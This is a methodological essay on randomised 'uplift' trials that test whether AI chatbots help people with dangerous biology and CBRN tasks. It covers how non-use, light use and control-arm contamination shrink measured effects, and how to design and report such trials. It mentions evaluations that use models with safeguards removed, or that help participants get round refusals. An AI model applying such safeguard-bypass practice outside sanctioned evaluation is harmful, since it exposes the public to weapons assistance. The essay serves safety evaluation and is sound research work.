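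The definition of a user can also unintentionally depend on the outcome. Participants who succeed in the second week have no reason to send more messages, while those who keep failing may go on asking for two months. Defining a user as someone who sent at least 100 messages would then classify some of the participants who succeeded fastest as non-users. Counting only messages sent in the first week avoids this, but misses people who start late.

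Researchers should therefore register the definition before anyone sees the outcomes, and preferably before the trial begins. They could adapt wording like this:

> We will count a participant in either arm as a user if she sends at least one message about the task to a study model or a comparable chatbot during the study, even if the model refuses to answer. We will identify use from chat logs, network logs, an exit survey and an amnesty after the study. Coders who do not know the outcomes will decide unclear cases. We will separately report how many participants used a model on at least half of their study days. If we cannot establish whether a participant used a model, we will report results with her counted as a user and with her counted as a non-user. Our main analysis will include every randomised participant in her assigned arm.

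The low bar in the first sentence is deliberate, because people who fall below a higher one may still have received help.

### What the standards require

Two of Kelly and colleagues' guidelines deal directly with use. One is to track objectively who used what, follow partial compliance throughout the study, and check whether the arms broke the rules at different rates. The other includes checking that the access arm used AI and the control arm didn't. Elsewhere, they recommend listing non-adoption in advance as a way the study could fail, with criteria for detecting it. They also recommend monitoring use during the study and setting thresholds that trigger a review or a pause. This is good advice for a long trial, where researchers might otherwise discover only in the last week that a third of the access arm never logged in.

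As an example, Kelly and colleagues define compliance as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. This seems too strict for estimating the effect of use, since someone who used it on 75% of tasks would count as non-compliant after getting most of the help. Kelly and colleagues also recommend the intention-to-treat effect as the main analysis and the complier effect as a "sensitivity check". A sensitivity check normally estimates the same quantity under different assumptions, but these are different effects, as they acknowledge in the same paper. The guidelines are new, and Kelly and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

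CONSORT has been through much more scrutiny. For the 2025 version, 317 people took part in the first round of a survey on possible changes, and 30 experts then met to decide on them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* covers an item under which researchers report, for each arm, how many people they assigned, how many received the intended treatment, and how many they analysed. A new item covers other care that participants received during the trial, which in an uplift trial would include other AI tools and help from human experts.

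The standard also requires researchers to define who is in each analysis. The EQUATOR Network's *21b. Definition of who is included in each analysis* advises against the labels "per protocol" and "modified intention-to-treat", because different papers use them for different groups. If researchers exclude people who had too little of the treatment, they should state the minimum needed to be included. In an uplift trial, they could write, for example, "we excluded 14 people in the access arm who sent fewer than five messages", which would also show readers that the exclusion applied to only one arm.

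Two related documents go further in separating the offer of a treatment from its use. *CONSORT extension for the reporting of randomised controlled trials conducted using cohorts* recommends that researchers report how many people were offered the treatment, how many accepted and how many received it. *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* recommends reporting separately who started the treatment, who persisted with it and how closely people adhered to it over time, along with how these were measured. If participants administer the treatment themselves, it also recommends a second method of measurement to check the first. This advice suits chatbot trials well, since a survey can detect use that the logs miss.

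Medical researchers often haven't reported adherence, which is how closely participants followed their assigned treatment. According to the EQUATOR Network, only a third of the 192 drug trials in one review of prominent journals reported adherence, and 46% of the 111 trials in another review gave results on it. AI researchers would have to report use more consistently than this, although they have fewer journals and editors to require it.

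### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a safety index of AI companies, covers seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. It omits a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans.

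The entry gives the group sizes, time limit, tools, recruiters and graders. It omits how many people in the Claude group used Claude, how much they used it, and whether the analysis included everyone. The entry is a summary, so Anthropic may have reported these details elsewhere. But Paskov and colleagues cite the system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model) for that generation of Claude as an example of results that leave out key details of method for safety reasons. One of their interviewees complained that it is often hard to tell from such cards what researchers did in an uplift study, even whether participants had a day or a week.

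The number of users matters a great deal in groups this small, because each person in a group of eight who ignores the model lowers the share of users by 12.5 percentage points.

Anthropic has run more trials since then. It listed a "Creative Biology Uplift Trial" in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and in April it listed two trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. To interpret any of these results, readers first need to know how many participants used the model and which participants the analysis included.

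Figures on who used the model and how much would not help anyone build a weapon, so security is a poor reason to withhold them, though it is a good reason to withhold the details of a task. For sensitive information, Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, in which approved reviewers see more than the public does. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a forum post about Anthropic's September 2026 card, criticises the company for not asking third parties to verify its claims about chemical and biological risk. If a trial had only twenty participants, an outside reviewer with the chat logs could check the count of users in an afternoon.

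### The figures a report must contain

To recover both effects from the trial with 100 people per arm, a reader needs the successes in each arm (22 and 10) and the users in each arm (60 and 0). To judge how far to trust the results, she needs more. A full report gives:

- the number of people assigned to each arm, and the number whose outcome the researchers know;
- the outcome in each arm as assigned, with everyone included;
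- the definition of use, when the researchers registered it, and which records they used;
- the number of people in each arm who met the definition, and the number whose use is unknown;
- the outcomes of users and non-users within each arm, as counts or as means with standard deviations, which a reader needs to calculate the uncertainty in the complier effect;
- how use was spread across people and time, including how many stopped and when;
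- the number of users who met refusals, and the number who got nothing else;
- how the researchers looked for AI use in the control arm, what they found, and whether search summaries were available;
- any training, reminders or payments that encouraged people to use the model;
- everyone left out of any analysis, by arm, with the reason.

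## How non-use and light use shrink measured uplift

Once a report gives the share of users in each arm, a reader can work out how far non-use has pulled the measured effect down. The rule is a single multiplication:

effect of access = difference in use × complier effect

In the 100-person example, 0.60 × 20 points gives the 12 points. The derivation is short, and it shows what the rule depends on.

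### From the users to the whole arm

If the control arm of a trial can't access a model, every participant is either a complier or a never-user. Compliers make up a share c of participants, and they succeed at a rate p₀ without the model and p₁ with it. Never-users succeed at a rate q.

access arm = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × q

control arm = c × p₀ + (1 − c) × q

Randomisation gives both arms the same mix of people, apart from chance, so the never-users contribute the same amount to each. Subtracting the control arm's line from the treatment arm's cancels that contribution and leaves c × (p₁ − p₀), the share of users times the complier effect. The difference therefore doesn't depend on how well the never-users perform (q).

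The subtraction works only if never-users do equally well in both arms, so the offer must not affect people who ignore it. Statisticians call this assumption the exclusion restriction, and randomisation doesn't guarantee it.

As the earlier release calculation showed, the effect of access rises and falls with how much people use the model. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) notes the same problem with drugs, whose use in a trial often differs greatly from their use after release.

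### When the control arm uses a model too

Now suppose 10 of the 100 people in the control arm secretly use an equally good model. They succeed 30% of the time and the other 90 succeed 10% of the time, so the control arm has 3 + 9 = 12 successes. The access arm still has 22, so the effect of access falls from 12 points to 10.

Those ten are always-users. The access arm's 60 users include about ten always-users too, so they cancel out, as the never-users did. That leaves 50 compliers in every 100, and 0.50 × 20 = 10. The formula therefore needs the difference in use between the arms (60% minus 10%), not the share of users in the access arm. It also assumes that there are no defiers.

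Contamination on this scale is common in other fields. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covered 234 articles on mental-health trials, of which 23 measured what share of the control arm had received the treatment. The median was 13%, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 5% to 33%. In the example, contamination of 5% would leave an effect of 11 points, 13% would leave 9.4, and 33% would leave 5.4. An uplift trial that blocks AI may have less contamination. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm told Hong and colleagues that they had occasionally used AI.

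*A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* notes that people often learn from a trial's information that the new treatment might work, and then seek it out. Researchers could cause the same problem in an uplift trial with a consent form that explains how powerful chatbots have become.

The arithmetic changes if the control arm uses a different model from the access arm. Suppose the ten control users had an older chatbot that added only 10 points. The control arm would have 11 successes, and the effect of access would be 11 points instead of the 10 the formula predicts. The extra point comes from the always-users, who now benefit from being in the access arm because its model is better. If the older chatbot gave such bad advice that all ten failed, the control arm would have only 9 successes. The effect of access would then be 13 points, more than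 in a trial with no contamination. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* warns that contamination can exaggerate an effect as well as weaken it, and that recruiting more people corrects neither error.

### Ratios shrink differently

Many papers report uplift as a ratio, such as "three times as likely to succeed". In the example, the ratio for people who use the model is 30% divided by 10%, or 3.0. For everyone offered the model, whether or not they use it, the ratio is 22% divided by 10%, or 2.2. If 10% of the control group also uses the model, the ratio falls to 22% divided by 12%, or 1.83.

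These ratios hold only if users and non-users would do equally well without the model. The difference between the arms doesn't depend on that condition. In each row below, 60% of the access arm use the model, nobody in the control arm does, and the model triples the users' success rate.

| Users, without and with the model | Non-users | Control arm | Access arm | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
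| 10% and 30% | 10% | 10% | 22% | 12 points | 2.2 |
| 5% and 15% | 17.5% | 10% | 16% | 6 points | 1.6 |
| 15% and 45% | 2.5% | 10% | 28% | 18 points | 2.8 |

The difference between the arms is always 60% of what the users gained. To get the ratio's excess over 1, multiply the excess among users by the share of the control arm's successes that come from people who would have used the model. That share is 60% in the first row, 30% in the second and 90% in the third. If the users are weak and the non-users strong, the headline ratio can be modest even when the model triples the users' chances.

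A reader can estimate the share if the report gives the outcomes of non-users. In the first row, the 40 non-users in the access arm had 4 successes. About 4 of the control arm's 10 successes therefore probably came from similar people, and the other 6 from people who would have used the model if offered it. This estimate is valid only if nobody in the control arm used a model.

Ratios also don't show the size of the absolute difference. Murray and colleagues point out that tripling a 10% risk adds 20 percentage points, while tripling a 1% risk adds only 2. They therefore recommend reporting both ratios and absolute differences, which seems especially sensible for tasks that very few people complete successfully. In the hormone trial described earlier, the extra risk over eight years was 0.83 percentage points when participants were compared by assigned group and 1.44 with full adherence.

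### A large effect in a few people

So far, we have assumed that each person either uses the model or doesn't. Real participants vary in how much they use it, and the effect of access is an average over all of them, including those who barely used it. In the next example, everyone would succeed 10% of the time without the model.

| Use of the model | People | Success rate with access | Gain per person | Points added to the arm |
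|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10% | 0 points | 0 |
| Light | 50 | 12% | 2 points | 1 |
| Heavy | 10 | 60% | 50 points | 5 |
| Whole access arm | 100 | 16% | | 6 |

The trial would report an effect of 6 points, 5 of which come from ten people whose chance of success rose from 10% to 60%. If a determined attacker would behave like those ten, the 6-point effect greatly understates how much the model could help him.

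Dividing the measured uplift by the share of users gives 10 points if a single message counts as use and 60 if only heavy use counts. Neither result recovers the 50 points, and no group in the table gained either amount.

When people use a model in different amounts, the division estimates a weighted average of the effect of each step up in use. Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens showed this in a 1995 paper, which *Bridging Methodologies* (Girard and Guyonvarch, 2024) includes in its account of the complier effect. Here, access moves 60 people from no use to light use, and 10 of those on to heavy use. If light use is worth 2 points to everybody, the step from light to heavy use is worth 48 points to the ten who take it. The effect of access is 0.60 × 2 plus 0.10 × 48, which is 6 points again. Dividing by the average number of steps per person (0.70) gives about 8.6 points per step. The small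 first step counts six times as much in that average as the large second one, because access moves six times as many people up it.

This doesn't show that light users would gain 50 points if they used the model more, because the heavy users may have been better at using it or working on problems that suited it. More use also doesn't always help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports from its interviews that people with access often "underuse" AI compared with what researchers expect, but some interviewees had also seen people "overuse" it, for example by forgetting that they could also search the internet.

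Non-use and light use often occur together. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial of AI note-taking tools in which roughly 15% of the physicians with access never used their tool, and the tools were used in only about 30% to 34% of visits. The rate of use was therefore much lower when measured by visit than by physician.

### The cost in participants

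A smaller effect is harder to tell apart from chance. In the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101*, the economist David McKenzie gives the rule of thumb that the number of participants a trial needs is proportional to one over the square of the difference in use between groups. If the effect halves, researchers must also halve their margin of error. That margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, so they need four times as many.

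With a difference in use of 60%, a trial needs about 2.8 times as many people as it would with full use. At 50% it needs 4 times as many, at 25% it needs 16 times, and at 10% it needs 100 times. *Estimating Treatment Effects with Big Data When Take-up is Low* (Lara Ibarra, McKenzie and Ruiz-Ortega, 2021) reports an extreme case, a financial-education course for credit-card clients in Mexico that only 0.8% took up. At that rate, a trial would need more than 15,000 times as many people.

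J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials on poverty, notes that with 25% take-up researchers must offer the treatment to 16 times as many people as with full take-up, but deliver it to only 4 times as many. This limits the extra cost if the treatment is the main expense. It saves very little in a laboratory uplift trial, because a participant who never opens the model still needs a bench, materials and a wage.

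The exact numbers depend on the success rates. The table uses the standard formula for comparing two percentages, with a two-sided 5% test. The third column gives the number of people per arm needed for a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The last column gives the chance of detecting it with 55 people per arm, the number that the median study Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners would have had if split into two equal arms.

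| Situation | Success rates | People needed per arm | Chance of detection with 55 per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with access uses the model | 10% and 30% | about 82 | 75% |
| 60% use it | 10% and 22% | about 194 | 40% |
| 60% use it, and so do 10% of the control arm | 12% and 22% | about 294 | 28% |
| The mix of light and heavy users above | 10% and 16% | about 658 | 15% |

194 is about 2.4 times 82, whereas the rule predicts 2.8 times. The rule assumes that results vary equally at every success rate, but a yes-or-no outcome varies less at 22% than at 30%, so the smaller effect is slightly easier to detect than the rule predicts.

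For new causal claims, Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter test that allows a 0.5% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. The same formula then gives a larger required sample of about 131 people per arm with full use and about 309 with 60% use.

Low use reduces a trial's power less when the people who would gain most are the ones who take up the treatment. In the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, McKenzie gives the example of a trial that has a 99.7% chance of detecting the effect with full take-up. That chance falls to 64.7% if half the people take up the treatment for reasons unrelated to their gains, but only to 90.4% if the half who would gain most take it up. He still advises planning with the simple inverse-square rule, because researchers rarely know beforehand how closely take-up will match gains.

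A trial that can detect an effect of access may still estimate the effect of use imprecisely. *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016) criticises the usual shortcut because it treats the difference in use as a known number. Researchers have to estimate that difference from the same participants as the effect of access, and errors in the two estimates are generally correlated.

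Investigators can easily misjudge how many participants will use what they are offered. *The Trial within Cohorts (TwiCs) study design in oncology* (2022) describes cancer trials that offer a treatment to randomly chosen members of an existing group of patients, and many of those offered it decline. In three of these trials, the refusal rate differed from what the investigators expected, and they had to revise the sample size partway through. An uplift trial that starts everyone on the same day, as the 2025 laboratory trial did, can't easily add people once it finds that use is low.

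### What "no large uplift" can mean

Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that the effect is small, so a claim of no large uplift depends on the upper confidence limit. When some participants who are offered the model don't use it, that limit falls for the effect of offering the model and rises for the effect of using it.

The table below compares the earlier trial with 60% use with three other trials of the same model. Each trial has 100 people per arm and a control arm with no AI, and each happens to get exactly the expected result. As before, the limit for use is the limit for access divided by the share of users.

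| Share of access arm using the model | Success rates | Upper 95% limit for access | Upper 95% limit for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% and 10% | 31 points | 31 points |
| 60% | 22% and 10% | 22 points | 37 points |
| 25% | 15% and 10% | 14 points | 57 points |
| 10% | 12% and 10% | 11 points | 107 points |

A developer that had promised to stay below 25 points would fail with the trial in which everyone used the model. If it reported only the limit for access, it would pass with any of the other trials, and by the widest margin with the one in which hardly anyone opened the model. That trial's limit of 107 points for use is higher than any possible gain, since someone who already succeeds 10% of the time can gain at most 90 points. A trial with so few users therefore puts no limit on the effect of use.

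Contamination, meaning use of the model by the control arm, also shrinks measured uplift. If 60% of the access arm use the model and control-arm use rises from zero to 10%, the upper limit on the effect of access falls from 22 points to 20, but the upper limit on the effect of use rises from 37 to 41. Failing to prevent contamination therefore makes the headline result look safer, even though we learn less about the model.

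Even the limit for use applies only to compliers. The trial doesn't show what the model would do for the 40 people in every 100 who didn't open it. If they had all used it, anywhere from none to all of them might have succeeded, so, leaving chance aside, the effect of making everyone use the model could be anything from 8 to 48 points. The same problem arises in medical trials. For the Norwegian screening trial, Murray and colleagues report that, without further assumptions about the people who stayed away, screening everyone could have changed the ten-year risk of death by anything from a 5.9-point fall to a 29.3-point rise.

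Non-use and light use limit what published claims of limited uplift can show about the effect of using a model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 527 red teams (groups that play the attacker) on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Uplift was below the paper's threshold overall and slightly above it for radiological tasks. A table in the paper compares the trial with earlier ones by sample size, design, statistical methods and main finding, but has no column for how many participants used the model. The result is good evidence about the effect of use if nearly every team with access relied on the model throughout, but much weaker evidence if a third of them barely opened it. Similarly, Hong and colleagues conclude from a pooled analysis that an effect larger than 2.62-fold is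 unlikely for a typical task, but this limit applies to the effect of access.

A developer can avoid the problem by stating both limits. For the trial with 60% use, it could write: "Offering the model to people like our participants added at most 22 percentage points. Among people who use it when they can, the data are compatible with a gain of up to 37 points." The second sentence relies on the assumptions behind dividing by the rate of use, so the developer would have to defend those too.

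### When non-use hides nothing

Low use isn't evidence that a model has a large effect that the trial missed. If 60% of participants use the model and it doesn't help them, offering it produces no uplift, and getting everyone to use it might not change that.

Non-use can also make harm look smaller. If the model's advice lowered its users' success rate from 10% to 5%, a trial with 60% use would show a loss of 3 points instead of 5, and heavier use would increase the measured loss. Lobentanzer describes a real case of harm, a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools because they lost more time checking and repairing the code than they saved writing it.

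However, as Murray and colleagues note, if using the model has no effect, the arms are guaranteed not to differ only when the trial is blinded. In an uplift trial, control participants could feel cheated and give up early, which would make a useless model appear to provide uplift.

People may also skip the model where it wouldn't help them. In the earlier case where the 40 non-users would have gained nothing from the model, requiring everyone to use it adds 12 points, the same as offering it. If the model would have confused them so badly that they all failed, requiring it would add only 8. The complier effect is 20 points in both cases, so non-use shrinks the measured effect compared with what users gained, but the whole group could not have gained more than the 12 points measured. Light use may not hide any uplift either, since someone who asks the model to plan her week and watches videos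 to learn a hand technique may be using each for what it does best.

To choose well whether to use a model, people need to know what would help them, and beginners often don't. McKenzie's example is a badly managed firm that turns down management training because it doesn't know it is badly managed. A participant who hasn't noticed her mistake has no reason to ask a chatbot about it, although she may be the person it would help most. If non-users would have gained more than users, the trial misses more uplift than the share of non-users suggests.

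In the World Bank post, McKenzie advises aiming for take-up of at least 75% to 80%, unless the treatment helps only a few people and hurts almost everyone else. He sees less reason to push take-up from 90% to 100% when people can judge their own gains, because the remaining 10% may have been right to decline.

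## Designing a trial in which the effect of use can be studied

Handing out logins alone will rarely achieve the 75% to 80% take-up that McKenzie recommends. To raise take-up, researchers can recruit people who are likely to use the model, train them, make the model easier to use, pay them for results, or require them to use it. Most of these steps change who is in the trial or what the access arm receives, so they change the estimand as well as the number of users. Researchers can also let participants choose whether to use the model and randomise something that encourages use, which lets them study access and use in the same trial.

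### Screening and run-in periods

Suppose that 60 of every 100 applicants to a trial would use the model if they were given access, and 40 would not. A test of AI skill at recruitment turns away 30 of the 40 non-users and none of the users, which leaves 70 people. Use rises from 60% to 86% and the effect of access from 12 points to 17, although the model helps its users no more than before. Such screening suits a developer who is worried about attackers already skilled with chatbots. But the 17 points would overstate the effect of access for a public in which 40% ignore the model.

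Researchers can enrol people of all skill levels and randomise separately within each level of AI skill and subject expertise, as Kelly and colleagues recommend. The trial can then report separate effects for skilled and unskilled people. It will probably be too small to compare the two effects precisely, because showing that an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as detecting the effect itself.

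*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers uplift studies only in an appendix of preliminary guidance, based on interviews with people who have run such studies. The appendix recommends reporting participants' existing experience with AI, and warns that an AI company's own employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers.

Researchers can use a run-in period to select participants by behaviour instead of skill. Everyone gets the model for, say, a week to use on an unrelated task, and researchers randomise only those who keep using it. The others leave before assignment, so the arms stay comparable, which they might not if researchers dropped non-users afterwards. The result applies only to people who would keep using the model in such a run-in. The run-in also gives the future control arm a week's practice, and some of those people may carry on using a model at home after losing access. Kelly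 and colleagues suggest, for ethical reasons, offering the control arm AI access after the study, which might also make it easier for them to go without it during the trial.

### Training everyone or only the access arm

People can miss much of what a model offers for simple reasons. For example, *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that participants may not realise they can upload pictures of their experiments and ask for help. Most of its interviewees thought that participants in a test of maximal capability, which measures how much a model could help skilled users, should receive AI training or already know the tools. The training can be short; in *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave law students about ten minutes of it.

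If everyone trains before randomisation, the difference between the arms is the effect of giving the model to trained people. If only the access arm trains, the treatment is the model plus the training. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that the training may also teach some chemistry or biology, and suggests training both arms. Kelly and colleagues also advise against bundling AI with additional training.

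Suppose the model adds 12 points and the course adds 4 more by teaching some laboratory skills. A trial that trains only the access arm will show a 16-point difference. Dividing by the 60% who used the model gives about 27 points for the effect of use, when the true figure is 20. If both arms take the course, the 4 points cancel out.

Training the control arm has a drawback, because it teaches people to use a tool that the trial forbids them to use. Sometimes it is also right to test the model and the training together. For example, a company that plans to sell its model with a compulsory tutorial needs to know their combined effect.

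### Interfaces, payment and refusals

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly chose who could use AI. Students in the AI arm sat at a computer with ChatGPT already open and logged in. Staff told them they could use it, and their pay depended on how well they did. Even so, only about 70% used AI.

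*The GPT Surprise* (2024) describes a much weaker offer in a free online coding course. The researchers gave 3,581 students access to GPT-4 through a button in the sidebar and emailed them about it. Only 14.2% used it before the midterm exam.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* advises researchers to make the AI tool easy and enjoyable to use, and to test any custom interface thoroughly beforehand. Kelly and colleagues want both arms to have the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control arm. This makes sense if the researchers have built a page that combines the model with search and a notebook, since the control arm would otherwise lack the notebook too. But if the developer will release the interface along with the model, the interface is part of the treatment.

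*STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests paying participants an hourly wage plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Bonuses should make people try harder, but someone who trusts videos more than chatbots may just watch more videos. Paying participants to send messages would produce more messages, but many of them would probably be useless.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices working on computer-based biology problems. Most participants in the written tasks were in-person staff who were paid an hourly wage without bonuses. The researchers argue that these participants had little or no reason to cheat. However, the participants also had less reason to persist than a real attacker would.

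Researchers also have to choose whether the model can refuse. For a test of maximal performance, *STREAM (ChemBio)* says they may need a version without safeguards, or may need to help participants get round them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with three arms and 30 experts, which used both the standard Claude 3 and a version trained only to be helpful. With a control arm and those two models, researchers can estimate the effect of the released model, its effect once someone has defeated the safeguards, and the difference the safeguards make. But 30 people make only about ten per arm, far too few to measure any of these well.

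Removing refusals may not always make much difference. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

Researchers also have to decide how many models to provide. With several, participants can check one model's answer against another's, but the trial provides less evidence about any single model. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and only 11% of participants used it, so their result is about the effect of having a collection of models and provides little evidence about Opus 4 itself.

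### Why required use can mislead

The most direct way to increase use is to tell participants to use the tool. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) describes a trial of PowerGPT, a tool that chooses statistical tests and calculates sample sizes. Half of the 36 participants received the tool and brief training, and were told to rely solely on the tool. The other half used textbooks, statistical software and search engines, without AI. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of gaining the tool, receiving the training and giving up other resources. This design may be acceptable for a tool that does the whole job, but it is a poor way to test a chatbot on a task with many different steps.

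Suppose a task requires a person to succeed at two steps, planning and a hand technique. The model raises success at planning from 50% to 80%. For the hand technique, 60% of people succeed after watching a video, but only 40% after following the model's written description.

| How people work | Planning | Hand technique | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Model for planning, video for the technique | 80% | 60% | 48% |
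| Model for both, as required | 80% | 40% | 32% |

Requiring participants to use the model adds 2 points, compared with 18 when they use it sensibly. A developer that required everyone to use the model in order to measure its largest effect would miss nearly all of that effect. The 2-point estimate is correct for people who follow the rule, but attackers outside the trial don't have to follow it and will watch a good video if they find one.

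Pushing participants to ask a model more questions can also give them more wrong answers along with the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models in the 2025 laboratory trial frequently gave participants incorrect advice.

Required use, by contrast, can reveal a gain that free choice hides when people are bad at judging where the model would help. This would happen if the model's description were better than the video and participants didn't know it. A softer rule may reveal some of the same gain. Researchers can ask participants to consult the model once at every step but let them ignore its answer. They can also have the software offer advice unprompted, which ensures that participants receive advice but not that they follow it. Contractor and Reyes mention a 12-week chess programme in which one version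 of an AI gave tips automatically at key moments and another also let students ask for them.

### A third arm with coaching

A better design keeps the control arm and the ordinary access arm, and adds a third arm in which people get the same access plus coaching. People in both access arms can still choose not to use the model.

| Arm | Used the model | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 10 |
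| Access | 60 | 22 |
| Access and coaching | 85 | 30 |

As before, access adds 12 points, and dividing by 0.60 gives 20 points for the people who use the model without coaching. Coaching raised use by a further 25 percentage points and success by a further 8. If it helped only by getting more people to use the model, the effect among those people is:

(30% − 22%) ÷ (85% − 60%) = 8 points ÷ 0.25 = 32 points

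In an ordinary trial, these 25 people would have ignored the model, and we couldn't have learned how much they stood to gain from it. Here they gain more than the people who used it without coaching, so the ordinary trial missed a good deal of uplift. If the coached arm had produced only 23 successes, the same calculation would give 4 points, and we would conclude that most of the 25 had lost little by ignoring the model. Neither result measures the effect of use on the 15 people who didn't use the model even with coaching.

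The calculation fails if coaching also makes existing users better at using the model, because the trial's results don't show how many of the 8 extra successes came from them. If coaching raised the gain among the original 60 users from 20 points to 25, they would account for 3 of the extra successes, leaving 5 for the new users, whose gain would be 20 points. If it raised the original users' gain to 30 points, the new users' gain would be only 8 points.

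Reminders therefore suit this calculation better than lessons, because a reminder to open the model doesn't teach anyone to write a better prompt. If the coaching includes lessons, researchers should rely mainly on the 20-point difference between the coached arm and the control arm. That difference is the effect of offering the model together with coaching, and estimating it requires no assumption about how the coaching works.

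The effect among people who used the model because they were coached is also hard to measure precisely. With 100 people per arm, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from about −4 to 20 points. Dividing by 0.25 gives an interval of about −16 to 80 points for the effect among these people. The trial would need about 630 people in each of the two access arms to have a 90% chance of detecting the 8-point difference.

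Chen and Bao used this three-arm design with 164 law students taking an exam. Training raised use from 26% to 41%, and students given access and training scored 0.27 grade points higher than students given access alone, or roughly a third of a letter grade. Dividing 0.27 by the 15-point difference in use gives an effect of 1.8 grade points for the students who used AI because of the training. I find it hard to believe that a chatbot added this much to one exam, especially since access without training didn't improve grades. The training may have helped in ways besides increasing use, or chance may have exaggerated the difference. Chen and Bao's method separates the effect of more students using AI from the effect of students using it better. Their estimates suggest that training worked mainly by getting more students to use AI, but the confidence intervals are wide.

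Zhang and colleagues also encouraged everyone in their AI condition to use the models. No group had access without encouragement, so the trial can't show what difference the encouragement made.

Coached participants may pass on what they have learned to people in the ordinary access arm, which would make the two arms more alike. To prevent this, the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested scheduling the arms at different times or recruiting them from places far apart.

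### Random encouragement

If everyone already has the model, researchers can't withhold it, but they can still randomise who is encouraged to use it. Suppose a daily reminder raises use from 50% to 60% and success from 20% to 22%. Dividing the 2-point rise in success by the 0.10 rise in use gives an effect of 20 points among people who use the model only when reminded.

The compliers in a trial that randomises reminders to use AI aren't the same people as the compliers in a trial that randomises access. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba gave randomly chosen customer-service agents an AI assistant. The paper estimates the effect of use among agents who used AI more because they had been given access. That group includes keen users who wouldn't have needed a reminder.

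A daily reminder may also make people work harder on the task, whether or not they open the model. The other arm should therefore get a reminder that mentions the task but not AI. Offering AI can also have unexpected side effects. In *The GPT Surprise*, the offer of GPT-4 reduced students' engagement with the course, possibly including some students who never opened the chat.

One expert told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release products in stages anyway, so randomising who gets them first would add little burden. If a company randomises the order, it can estimate the effect of earlier access. To estimate the effect of use as well, it needs records of who used the product.

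### Random tasks or days

Researchers can randomly assign each person's tasks or days to access or no access, rather than assigning the person to one arm for the whole trial. Suppose two people each attempt ten small tasks with access to the model and ten without. The stronger one solves 9 with access and 8 without, and the weaker one solves 3 and 1. A trial that happened to put the stronger person in the control arm and the weaker one in the access arm would find success rates of 80% without access and 30% with it. The model would look harmful, even though both people do better with access.

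This design estimates the effect of access on a task. If researchers record whether people use the model on each task, they can also estimate the effect of use on the tasks where people use it when they have access, under the same assumptions as before. The trial needs fewer people because it compares each person with herself.

Zhang and colleagues had ten people without a science background alternate between tasks with and without AI. The order was fixed, so a participant who knew that her next task allowed AI could have saved a hard question for it. Researchers can prevent this by randomly assigning each task to a condition only after the participant has opened it.

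People may learn things from the model that also help them when they don't have it. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had been allowed to use AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI a week later. In a trial that randomised days, learning like this would raise results on the days without AI and make the model look less useful. The design works best with many short, unrelated tasks. It works badly for a laboratory procedure that takes weeks, because participants can use advice they wrote down on a day with AI on later days without it.

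*First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a crossover trial in which 101 physicians moved between conditions. One condition allowed no AI, another provided a chat with a single model, and a third let physicians use any tool they liked, including AI. Physicians did better in the second and third conditions than in the first. The third condition shows the effect of letting people choose their tools, which may be closer to ordinary work than assigning them one.

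Researchers can even randomise within a single day's work. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a five-week study of 25 clinical psychology students who practised on simulated patients. After they practised, the software randomly assigned them one of four ways to review the session, some with AI feedback. One outcome was how well they used their skills in the next chat. In an uplift trial, researchers could similarly randomise whether a participant who gets stuck receives a suggestion to ask the model. This would measure the effect of the suggestion on the participant's next step, when help matters most, but would miss any benefit that took weeks to appear.

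### The model on its own

Researchers can also give the task to the model without a human participant. This can help explain a small effect of access or use, though it doesn't identify either effect. If the model does badly alone, more use probably won't help. If it does well alone and people with access do badly, they probably aren't using it effectively, as Zhang and colleagues concluded about many of their novices.

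The score a model gets working alone isn't an upper limit on how well people can do with it, since a person who catches its mistakes can do better than either would alone. For a task done by hand, researchers can test only the model's written advice.

### Choosing a design

| Decision | Design | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model to the public | Access and control arms, with ordinary users and no extra encouragement | The effect of access |
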